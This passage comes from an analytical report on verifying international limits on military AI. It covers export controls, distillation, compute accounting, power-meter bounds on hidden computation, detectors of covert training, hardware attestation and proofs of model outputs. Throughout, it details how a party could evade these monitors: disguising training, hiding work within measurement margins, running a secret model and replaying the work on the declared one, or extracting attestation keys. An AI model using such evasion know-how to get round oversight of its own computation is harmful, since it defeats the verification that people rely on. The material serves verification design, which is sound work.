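Like the June order, the rule mostly depends on who the customer is. A Chinese online shop and a Chinese arms company are subject to the same limit. The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, which BIS considers less of a security threat. This exception again relies on a promise of civilian use. A data centre operator that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese video company would have to know that the chips were recommending videos and not training a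 language model, but the customer can switch from one to the other by loading different software.

Ownership can also be hard to establish. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its end-user restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. It suspended the change two months later, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

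### Openly published weights

When a developer openly publishes a model's weights, export officials have no buyer to question or shipment to track. Export rules generally exempt published material, and even the January 2025 control excluded published weights. Khawam concludes that developers lose control of the weights as soon as they publish them.

The best-documented military case is ChatBIT. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by adapting one of Meta's Llama 2 models for military question-answering and intelligence work. The model had 13 billion weights, few enough to run on a single data-centre chip. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, which Meta's head of AI research called a drop in the ocean compared with the data used to train leading models.

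Meta's licence prohibited military use, so everyone who downloaded Llama had in effect promised to use it only for civilian purposes. Meta said the Chinese army's use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. The evidence came from papers the researchers had published. A ministry that kept its work secret could have done the same thing without outsiders noticing. A few days after the report, Meta changed its policy to let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, but still barred the Chinese army from using it.

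ChatBIT shows that a licence condition does very little to prevent military use once a model's weights are public. It was a research project, and there is no public evidence that any Chinese army unit relied on it, so it doesn't show that Llama gave the army an important advantage.

### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. At an illustrative price of $10 per million text fragments, a million answers of 1,000 fragments each would cost $10,000. The developer still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and the copy is usually weaker than the original in areas that the questions didn't cover.

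On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). American companies do also use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

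Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the question, such as a comparison of the same model trained with and without distillation.

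Distillation also weakens the fingerprint checks that inspectors might use under a treaty. A distilled model has its own weights, so its fingerprint would not match any on a list of known American models, even if it behaved very much like one of them.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of export controls can reply that controls don't have to stop all smuggling to be useful. If officials seize one smuggled shipment in five, the smuggler has to buy 1.25 chips for every one delivered, and also pay the middlemen. Smuggled servers may come without repairs or technical support, and a company that depends on them can't plan a large data centre with much confidence. Khawam argues that controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious chokepoint, because even somebody who has downloaded a published model needs them to run it for a million soldiers.

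This is a strong reply when the aim is to slow a rival down. A control that stops 80 per cent of the chips has achieved most of its purpose. For the ability to run a particular kind of model, however, the delay is only as long as the quickest way around the control:

delay = min(time to train a similar model, time to distil one, time to steal the weights, time until somebody publishes an equivalent).

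If a rival under chip export controls would need three years to train a model but can download an equally good one after eight months, the controls delay it by eight months. Stricter inspections of chip buyers would not lengthen that delay, but they could limit how many copies of the model the rival can run at once, which may matter more in a long war.

Unaccounted-for chips are a much bigger problem for a treaty limit on use than for export controls, because one server would be enough to break the promise that states A and B made. If 99 per cent of A's chip purchases were accounted for, the missing 1 per cent of its 102,000 chips would still fill 127 eight-chip servers. Export records could help B estimate how many chips A owns, but B could learn almost nothing from them about who approved a strike.

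Export officials can also apply pressure that treaty inspectors may lack. A company that refuses a visit can lose its supply of American goods, which probably explains in part why companies cooperate. This threat works only while the buyer needs the seller's goods. A and B each have their own model and chips already installed, so B would have no shipment to withhold if A turned its inspectors away.

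## Accounting for computing power

If A lets B's inspectors in, they can do more than count its chips. They can also use compute accounting, which means checking that A's declared work explains nearly all the computing its chips have done. For example, if 1,000 chips ran for 30 days, they supplied 720,000 chip-hours, and A has to show how it used them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that computing power is easier to account for than the other things AI needs, because AI chips are specialised and bulky. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space. The paper's proposals cover only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. That scale suits an agreement about training the next leading model, but a single server could be enough to break A and B's promise.

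### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, each of which is a claim that inspectors have to confirm:

| Claim | How it could be false | Technical checks |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work is as described | A says that it answered customers' questions, but it trained a new model | Re-running samples of the work on trusted machines |
| The declared work has the properties that the agreement requires | A honestly declares training data that the agreement forbids | Tests of the declared models and data |
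| Declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres | A leaves a large job off its declaration | Power meters, other sensors, devices that record network traffic |
| There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | A runs chips at a site that it never declared | Chip inventories, searches for sites |

If all four claims are true, it follows that all of A's large-scale computing complies with the agreement. But a state that wants to cheat needs only one false claim, and will choose the one that inspectors are least likely to disprove. If the chances of detection are 90 per cent for three of the claims and 20 per cent for the fourth, the system as a whole has a chance of about 20 per cent. (Whistleblower schemes and interviews with staff could support all four.)

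Power meters and similar instruments mainly help check the third claim, but that check depends on the first claim being true. A list of jobs that adds up to 720,000 chip-hours is worthless if the operator invented the jobs. If an agreement only caps the number of chips a state may own, inspectors need to establish only the fourth claim, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing.

### Measuring from outside the chip

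AI chips record their own energy use and activity. Inspectors can't rely on these readings, because they pass through hardware and software that the inspected party controls. Researchers therefore study instruments outside the chip, such as a meter on the power cable or an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack. Engineers could add many of these to existing data centres. The owner would want to take a few apart first to check that they contain only measuring equipment.

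Another option is to record the data that enter and leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which inspectors put a device on the data centre's link to the outside world. The device computes a time-stamped fingerprint of all the traffic, and the operator must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This could be a good check on a service with outside customers, since nearly every job begins and ends with traffic on that link.

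No outside instrument counts operations directly. The simplest substitute is chip-hours, which inspectors can measure with a meter on each server. They then need to work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, which is hard because chips rarely run at full speed. Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

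Suppose the 1,000 chips are Nvidia H100s, and the operator declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, the run takes about 702,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours available that month, leaving 18,000 unexplained. At 50 per cent, which developers commonly achieve in training, it takes only 562,000. That leaves 158,000 unexplained, equivalent to 220 chips working on something else all month. Inspectors will accuse some honest operators of cheating if they assume high efficiency, but they may overlook a large hidden job if they assume it is low.

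### How much computing a power reading allows

Energy might narrow the gap, because every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how far it can. Over any period, the energy that a chip uses is

*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*₀,

where *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the average energy per operation, and *E*₀ is overhead, such as cooling and the power that the chip draws when idle. If *r* and *E*₀ were fixed, an inspector could read *E* from the meter and solve for *C*.

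The energy a chip uses per operation varies. On an A100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2020, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of the variation comes from the number format, since multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit ones. The values of the numbers can also change the energy by a factor of up to about 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. The chip's voltage has an effect too, which they did not measure but estimate at a factor of roughly 1.5.

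Even if inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation can take anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A reading of 219 joules above the overhead could therefore mean anywhere from 100 trillion to 199 trillion operations. A more accurate meter wouldn't help inspectors tell which workload in that range was run.

Kimpson and colleagues then ask how much undeclared work the meter could fail to exclude. They assume that the meter is perfect and that inspectors have confirmed by other means that the declared work took place in its declared format. The largest hidden computation, as a fraction of what the chip could have done in the period, is

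*β* = the smaller of [*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + Δ*E*₀/*C*ₘₐₓ] / *r*₃ and (1 − *h*)*γ*.

The symbols mean:

- *h*: the declared work as a fraction of the chip's capacity
- *r*₁ and *r*₂: the highest and lowest energy that an operation of the declared work could have used
- *r*₃: the lowest energy that a hidden operation could use
- Δ*E*₀: the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead energy
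- *C*ₘₐₓ: the most operations that the chip could do in the period, in the declared number format
- *γ*: the top speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by the top speed in the declared one

The first expression is an energy limit. Its numerator is the energy that inspectors can't attribute with certainty, and dividing by *r*₃ converts that energy into operations. The second is a time limit, since hidden work must fit into the time that declared work leaves free. As *h* grows, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, so *β* is largest where the two are equal.

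For the A100, *r*₁ − *r*₂ is 1.09 picojoules and *r*₃ is 0.51. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, which comes to 0.132 picojoules for each of the 312 trillion operations that the chip can do in a second. The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51, or 1.16. The time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. (*γ* is 2 because the chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and this is why the answer can exceed a whole chip.)

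With only a power meter and a confirmed number format, inspectors can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This figure combines several worst cases that may never occur together. To find out how much work could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of programs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 0.41 times declared capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure makes a power meter a weak check by itself.

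Extra knowledge reduces the bound considerably. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it:

| What inspectors know or assume | Largest hidden computation |
|---|---|
| The declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work uses as much energy per operation as a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead wasn't that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

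The third condition reduces the bound most. The figure of 0.51 picojoules for a hidden operation comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues measured two versions of a layer from a working language model and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many operations. Applying the higher figure seems fair if the worry is a hidden language model, although Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work needs that much energy.

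The second condition is harder to meet because inspectors would need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for determining it is ready to deploy. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work only lowers the bound to about 1. The table also assumes that the inspectors' own chips closely match those in the data centre. All the measurements come from A100s and rely on the chip's own energy counter rather than an outside meter.

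### Recognising training

The formula uses only total energy, but the way power rises and falls from moment to moment contains more information about the kind of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of idle time and the two stages of running a small language model, reading a prompt and generating an answer. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of this declared work. The detector flagged any five-second stretch that looked different and raised an alarm when it had flagged at least three of five successive stretches.

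On the test day, Kimpson mixed 192 training episodes, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into the declared work. The recording cut off four of them. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp, and separately Rahman and Tajdari, used examples of training to build classifiers in 2026 that distinguished training from other work with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy. When training was disguised in ways missing from those examples, detection fell to 43 per cent in the worst case. The designers of a detector built only from examples of permitted work don't need to anticipate disguises, but Kimpson did not test the disguise that most often got past the earlier classifiers.

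The detector's weak point is its reference, the recording of permitted work it learns from. If the reference omitted some permitted work, inspectors would easily notice the failure. When idle time was missing, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. A corrupt reference can be worse, because the monitor may treat training as normal and stay silent. In one test, the two parts of the reference did not cover the same work, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have seen what looked like perfect compliance.

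Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording, spread it over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the alarm goes off. Recording on several days helps because chips behave slightly differently from day to day. With a reference from a single session, the alarm flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days.

The test also used only one chip and a small model, with 168 million weights. The chip generated answers for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. If each of A's 100,000 civilian chips had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the evidence from many chips before investigating anything.

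A single meter on a data centre's main supply would be less intrusive than 100,000 probes. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all calculate and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference usually has no such rhythm because requests arrive at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts, using a technique from astronomers' searches for gravitational waves. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

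In simulated five-minute recordings, the detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so inspectors who judged each one separately would get about three false alarms a day at every data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per day, they still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise required 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model.

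These results are encouraging for detecting secret training, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre, not a real one. The detector also responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, so other work with a regular rhythm can set it off.

### Finding undeclared chips

Meters are useful only in buildings that inspectors know about. Inspectors can look for hidden buildings by tracking the chips or searching for the sites directly.

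Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, checking where each one is and who owns it. Cameras and hard-to-copy identification marks would help. Chips already in use are a bigger problem because nobody kept such records when millions of them were sold, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

The size of the sample depends on how many missing chips would matter. If *m* chips are missing from a list of *N*, and inspectors ask to see *n* at random, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is approximately

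1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ.

Suppose B has a reliable list of the 102,000 chips that A has received. If 1 per cent of them have gone to a secret site, B has a 95 per cent chance of discovering this by asking to see 300 chosen at random. If only eight are missing, enough for one server, B would have to ask for about 32,000 for the same chance. Detecting a small diversion through chip inventories therefore takes far more inspection than detecting a large one.

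Satellites can find the biggest data centres fairly easily. Smaller ones are harder to identify because they have no distinctive power signature, and large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of a data centre with 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. It cites an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts.

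Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, because they might be growing cannabis. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering each part of the grid with what customers' meters recorded there, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers more than 80 per cent.

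Grid data won't expose every site, so Parshall also estimates how many buildings inspectors would have to visit. The United States has roughly 235,000 places that could contain an unnoticed group of 16 chips. The table shows how many random visits a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one group within two years:

| Size of secret training run (operations) | Groups of 16 chips needed | Visits per year |
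|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding any one site is enough. Less favourable assumptions raise the middle figure to about 6,700. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so the programme would be large but not absurd.

The method would be impractical for a single group of 16 chips, because inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the 235,000 places, at about 112,000 a year. Parshall also assumes that the government can trust its own country's grid data, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. B would have to trust A's utilities, and A would probably open its military bases to inspectors last.

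### Military use within the margin of error

Suppose that B has met every condition for the strictest bound from the A100 tests, 0.059, and applies it to A's 100,000 civilian chips. Then

0.059 × 100,000 = 5,900.

Using power meters, B could not rule out hidden work equivalent to 5,900 chips in the civilian data centres, nearly three times the 2,000 that A may run for its armed forces. By the earlier estimate for an eight-chip server, 5,900 chips could handle about five million attack decisions a day. Measuring the overhead directly might cut the bound to 0.030, according to Kimpson and colleagues, but that would still allow 3,000 chips' worth of hidden work. To limit hidden work to what a single server can do, B would need a bound of 0.00008.

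Scaling up like this is only illustrative. Kimpson and colleagues tested chips one at a time and have no formula for a building full of them, where cooling and power equipment are shared. Newer chips may give different numbers. The bound is the largest hidden amount that the meter readings can't rule out, and it may be far more than A could hide.

The errors may not cancel out over 100,000 chips, because this margin comes mostly from things that the operator controls and so can be in the same direction on every chip. If each chip's error were random and independent, with a typical size of 5.9 per cent, the total error would be only about 19 chips' worth (0.059 multiplied by the square root of 100,000).

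Better meters would not solve A and B's problem, because A doesn't need to hide any computing. Its armed forces can send requests to the civilian chips, which run the declared model in the declared way. If A has declared that these chips do inference, B's instruments will find inference, and every chip-hour will be accounted for. A prompt of 2,000 text fragments and an answer of 500 take almost the same calculations whether the subject is late parcels or targets for an air strike. Different words produce different numbers inside the chip, which may slightly change its power use, but nobody has shown that B could infer the subject from meter readings.

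The power studies measure how much computing took place, or distinguish training from inference or declared from undeclared work. None is designed to distinguish military from civilian inference. Baker and colleagues list limits on specialised military models among the rules their methods might help to verify, but warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. They also consider power patterns too coarse to verify a rule that forbids particular kinds of deployment.

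The amount of inference could still hint at military use. If use of A's model doubled on the night of an attack, B might wonder whether A's military was responsible, but civilians also ask more questions when a war starts.

### Limits that accounting can support

Accounting is much better suited to limits on large training runs. Suppose that A's civilian chips are H100s and that the 0.059 bound applies to them. Hidden work equivalent to 5,900 chips running at full speed would take about six and a half months to reach 10²⁶ operations and more than five years to reach 10²⁷. B could therefore be fairly confident that A had not secretly trained a 10²⁷-operation model in its declared data centres during the past year. B could also check this independently from the rhythm in the power supply. But fine-tuning an existing model for military use takes far less computing, so A could easily hide it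 within the margin.

A cap on military computing is also feasible if the armed forces keep their chips in separate buildings. B could count the 2,000 chips, check their serial numbers, and put a meter on the main power supply, without needing to know what the chips were doing. By Parshall's figures, 2,048 H100s and their cooling draw about 3.3 megawatts, so a building that never draws more than this can't be running 20,000 of them at full load. B would have to adjust the power limit for newer chips, which do more work per watt.

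Such a cap would do little if officers could also use the 100,000 civilian chips. A would have to keep its armed forces off commercial clouds, at least for work the cap covers, and B would need a way to check this. The Pentagon is instead increasing its use of commercial models. If A accepted the restriction, the cap would limit how many drone feeds its forces could analyse at once, but it would not ensure that an officer approved each attack.

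## Proving which model runs where

To check that an officer approves each attack, B has to know which software runs between A's model and A's weapons. Deployment attestation, in which the machine itself supplies the evidence, may be able to show this, but a power meter can't.

Suppose A adds to its declaration that an eight-chip server at its northern headquarters runs the declared model. The same server runs the gate, a small program that blocks any firing order unless an officer has signed it with a personal key card. A also promises that its armed forces use no other copy of the model. B now has four claims to check:

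1. The weights on the server are the declared ones and not, for example, a fine-tuned variant.
2. The software around the weights is the declared software, including the gate.
3. All this is true of the server at the northern headquarters, and not just of a similar one that A keeps for inspections.
4. The model runs nowhere else.

A could lie about a server's weights, software or identity, or about whether there is another server, and tell the truth about the rest. Evidence from the server can help B check the first three, but it can't show that there isn't another server.

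### Hardware attestation

Some processors have a protected part that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Companies use it to keep their data secret from the cloud provider whose machines they rent. B's position is similar, since it wants reliable information from a machine that A owns. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the chip maker fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the secret key, but anyone can check the signature with the public one.
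2. When the machine starts, the chip accepts only basic control software that carries the maker's signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. As the rest of the software loads, the protected part computes a fingerprint, or hash, of it. This covers the operating system, the program that serves the model, and the gate.
4. The serving program loads the weights and computes their fingerprint too.
5. B sends a random number. The chip puts this number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it. Because the number is new each time, A can't send an old report.
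6. B checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the maker hasn't withdrawn the certificate, and compares the fingerprints with A's declaration.

In an Nvidia system, the AI chip works with a protected main processor from Intel or AMD. According to a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the AI chip's own report covers its driver and firmware, not the model. The serving program therefore has to provide the weights' fingerprint. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an arrangement in which this program is open source, so that an outsider can confirm that it fingerprints the weights it loads. Without that check, a rigged program could send B the declared file's fingerprint while running another model.

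*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a signed record for each answer, which ties the output to the input, the standing instructions and a fingerprint of the weights. The system computes the fingerprint only once, at startup, because fingerprinting a terabyte of weights at two gigabytes a second takes more than eight minutes.

B has never seen A's weights, so a matching fingerprint proves only that the server runs the model A declared, not what that model can do. Imamura proposes running an agreed test on the weights inside protected hardware, which then signs the result together with the fingerprint. B could then learn that the declared model failed a test of self-copying without receiving the model. A might run many tests and show B only the favourable results, so B should choose the tests. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute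 has already piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The technology also works at the scale that worries B. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes protected machines with up to eight AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still lists the lack of support for several chips as a central limitation. That criticism is out of date for a single server but still fair for training runs on thousands of chips.

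### Whom the inspecting party must trust

B has to trust the chip maker, the maker of the main processor and the factories not to have kept a copy of the secret key or issued a certificate for a fake chip. A Chinese inspector at an American site would rely on Nvidia and on Intel or AMD, all of them American companies. An American inspector at a Chinese site with Huawei chips would likewise rely on a Chinese company. B also needs to read the software or trust whoever wrote it.

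Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's design does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks", and attackers with physical access have already broken current protected hardware. A company that rents chips may consider this a small risk because the cloud provider has a reputation to lose. But a state that owns the machine can spend years working on it in a laboratory. If A extracted the secret key from one chip, it could sign a perfect report for a server with no gate.

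Imamura recommends placing such machines with a neutral host that has no reason to cheat. This could work for testing a model, but armies are unlikely to hand their classified servers to a neutral company. Ansari argues that treaty hardware needs to be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces, but doesn't need to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras this way. On its visits to the northern headquarters, B would then mainly look for signs that somebody had opened the server, which is a much more familiar job than searching its software.

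### Checking the answers

If B doesn't trust the hardware, it can check the model's computations. A would keep records of the model's work, and B would test some of them. The simplest test is to rerun the model on the same input, but this rarely gives exactly the same text because of rounding differences and random sampling.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness. A model scores every possible next text fragment, and the usual software adds random noise to the scores and picks the fragment with the highest total. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed, so an inspector with the same seed can reproduce the noise and predict the choice. In the paper's tests, more than 98 per cent of the fragments matched the prediction. When a fragment doesn't match, the inspector measures how far its score fell below the expected fragment's, and averages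 these gaps over many fragments.

Within 300 fragments, this method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a compressed version of itself that stored weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 fragments to detect. The operator does no extra computing, and the inspector can process a finished text three to five times as fast as the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion weights and did not try fine-tuned variants. A variant that behaves differently only on military topics might look normal on other topics, so B's sample would have to include military requests.

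Other methods also use the numbers that a model calculates while answering. In TOPLOC, the operator stores the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers from the model's final layer in compact form, and the inspector recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues' version of this idea recognised the 4-bit model from two fragments. However, this approach can't show that the model wrote the text. A could have a secret military model write an answer and then feed it to the declared model, whose internal numbers would fit the text perfectly. The seed test should catch this, because the secret model's fragments would often differ from those the seed predicts.

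Re-running is a problem for armed forces because B needs the weights, the input and the answer. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the re-run. The operator computes a commitment, a short number that fixes all the model's internal states without revealing them. The inspector then asks for proofs about selected layers and can check them without an AI chip. On Llama 2, this added 0.97 per cent to the operator's time, and the inspector's share was 0.12 per cent. But the set-up still gives the inspector the model and the input, and the checks on the commitment "do not establish provenance", meaning they do not show where the committed numbers came from.

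Zero-knowledge proofs offer more secrecy because they let a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here, the statement is that someone has weights with a certain fingerprint and that the answer was correctly calculated from the request. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per fragment for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-fragment answer would take about 15 days.

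*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the calculations. One such proof, for a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. An ordinary processor can check a proof of the same size in about 10 milliseconds. But sampling leaves room for cheating, and at the standard setting an operator could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

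| Method | Extra work for the inspected party | Work for the inspector | What it detects | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR, with a shared seed (2025) | Almost none | Re-runs the sampled texts | A 4-bit model within 300 fragments | Weights, input, answer and seed |
| DiFR, with internal numbers (2025) | Stores a few bytes per fragment | Re-runs the sampled texts | A 4-bit model within 2 fragments | Weights, input, answer and compressed internal numbers |
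| TensorCommitments (2026) | 0.97% of running time | 0.12% of running time, without an AI chip | Tailored attacks, up to 48% more robustly than the best earlier method | Weights, input and answer, but not all internal states |
| FlashProve (2026) | Proving time per chip of 71 to 93 times what eight H100s need to read the prompt | Checks a proof | Errors in a whole-number approximation of the model | No weights |
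| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 450 seconds for a very small model | About 10 milliseconds | Errors in half or more of the computation, at the standard setting | Request and answer, but no weights or hidden instructions |

The figures come from different models and machines, so they show orders of magnitude but can't be used to rank the methods. Song designed FlashProve-Next for customers who already know their own request, and a treaty version would also have to hide the request and the answer. The proof that FlashProve-Next's fastest version keeps secrets is also unfinished. For now, DiFR is the most practical of these methods if B can do the re-runs on a trusted computer inside A's network that releases only a pass or a fail.

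B can't do any of this without A's cooperation, because A would have to save the seeds or produce the proofs. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of commercial AI services, found that customers are in a similar position: they can't adopt any cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider by themselves.

### Why a proof does not identify a machine

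Song writes that a FlashProve-Next proof is about possessing a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". The proof depends only on the weights, the input and the intermediate steps, which are all numbers that any machine doing the same calculation can supply.

Suppose A runs a request on a secret server and then repeats it on the declared one. The declared server can produce a valid proof, and B learns nothing about the secret server. Song points out that repeating the work costs at least as much as doing it honestly. That expense protects a customer against a provider who substitutes a cheaper model to save money, but it would not deter A, which wants to hide military work and would willingly pay to run the request twice.

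A can also leave out the secret requests, since a proof about one answer contains no information about others. If B receives a million valid proofs, it knows that the declared model could have produced those million answers, but not whether there were other answers.

To connect an answer to a machine, B needs a signature made with the secret key in the machine's chip. The signature doesn't show which building the chip is in. B could combine it with a location check like those lawmakers have proposed for exported chips, or seal the server during a visit and check for the same seal and key on the next visit.

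### Other copies of the model

The only serious technical way to support the claim that a model runs nowhere else is to make stolen or hidden copies useless. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could keep the weights encrypted so that only chips with the right security features can decrypt them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes this as a "logical wall" around a group of trusted machines. The file could still be copied, but the copy would be unusable on any machine outside the wall.

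The wall has to be in place from the first day of training. If an engineer has ever saved an unencrypted backup, B can't know that A deleted it. The method is therefore too late for models already in use, and it can't apply to published weights. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that an attacker may need to break only one device to get a model out. A distilled copy could be made without breaking any device, because its makers need only the model's answers.

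Baker and colleagues propose that the declared data centres use chips that can't run a job without signing a certificate for it. A could then no longer omit a request it had sent to a declared chip. But the certificates wouldn't cover undeclared chips, so B would still have to look for hidden sites.

### What attestation adds to a military limit

Attestation is useful when a limit requires a particular piece of software. If the agreement requires the gate, A can publish the gate's source code. B can then compute the fingerprint itself and compare it with the server's report to see whether that exact program is running. A can keep the rest of its system secret if the gate is the only route to the weapons.

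Keeping the gate small helps because armed forces may add new software every few days, as the US Transportation Command did during the Iran war. If B had approved the system as a whole, any such change would alter its fingerprint. With a separate gate, A could change everything else as often as it liked.

A required log can work in a similar way. The program fingerprints each request and answer together with the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on the entire log. B collects the latest fingerprint from time to time. If the two states later dispute an incident, A can show B the relevant entries, and B can check whether anybody has changed or deleted them. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) uses a comparable chain for commercial services, along with signed receipts that tie each request to its answer. Guan cautions that a receipt doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out hidden instructions,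 so B would also want the hardware report.

Filters are less reliable. B can confirm that the server runs a filter that refuses to rank targets, but an officer might still get the same list by asking which buildings matter most to the enemy's supply lines. The gate proves only that somebody used an officer's card, not that the officer looked at the target.

None of these checks reveals the purpose of a request. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that finds weaknesses in a computer system, which is equally useful to the system's defenders and attackers. The two uses differ in what happens afterwards, and the chip has no reliable information about that.

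The server's report may show nothing wrong even if a cable runs from the model to a launcher and bypasses the gate. Inspectors would also have to trace the wiring or attest the launcher's own computer. They would need the same checks to verify any rule that keeps models away from weapons, such as the cloud-only term in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

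Aarne and Petrie propose building the inspection into the hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. It monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. If anyone opens the case, it erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip. A milder version only produces signed statements, such as "this chip ran no model except the declared one", while a stricter version blocks anything that breaks the rules.

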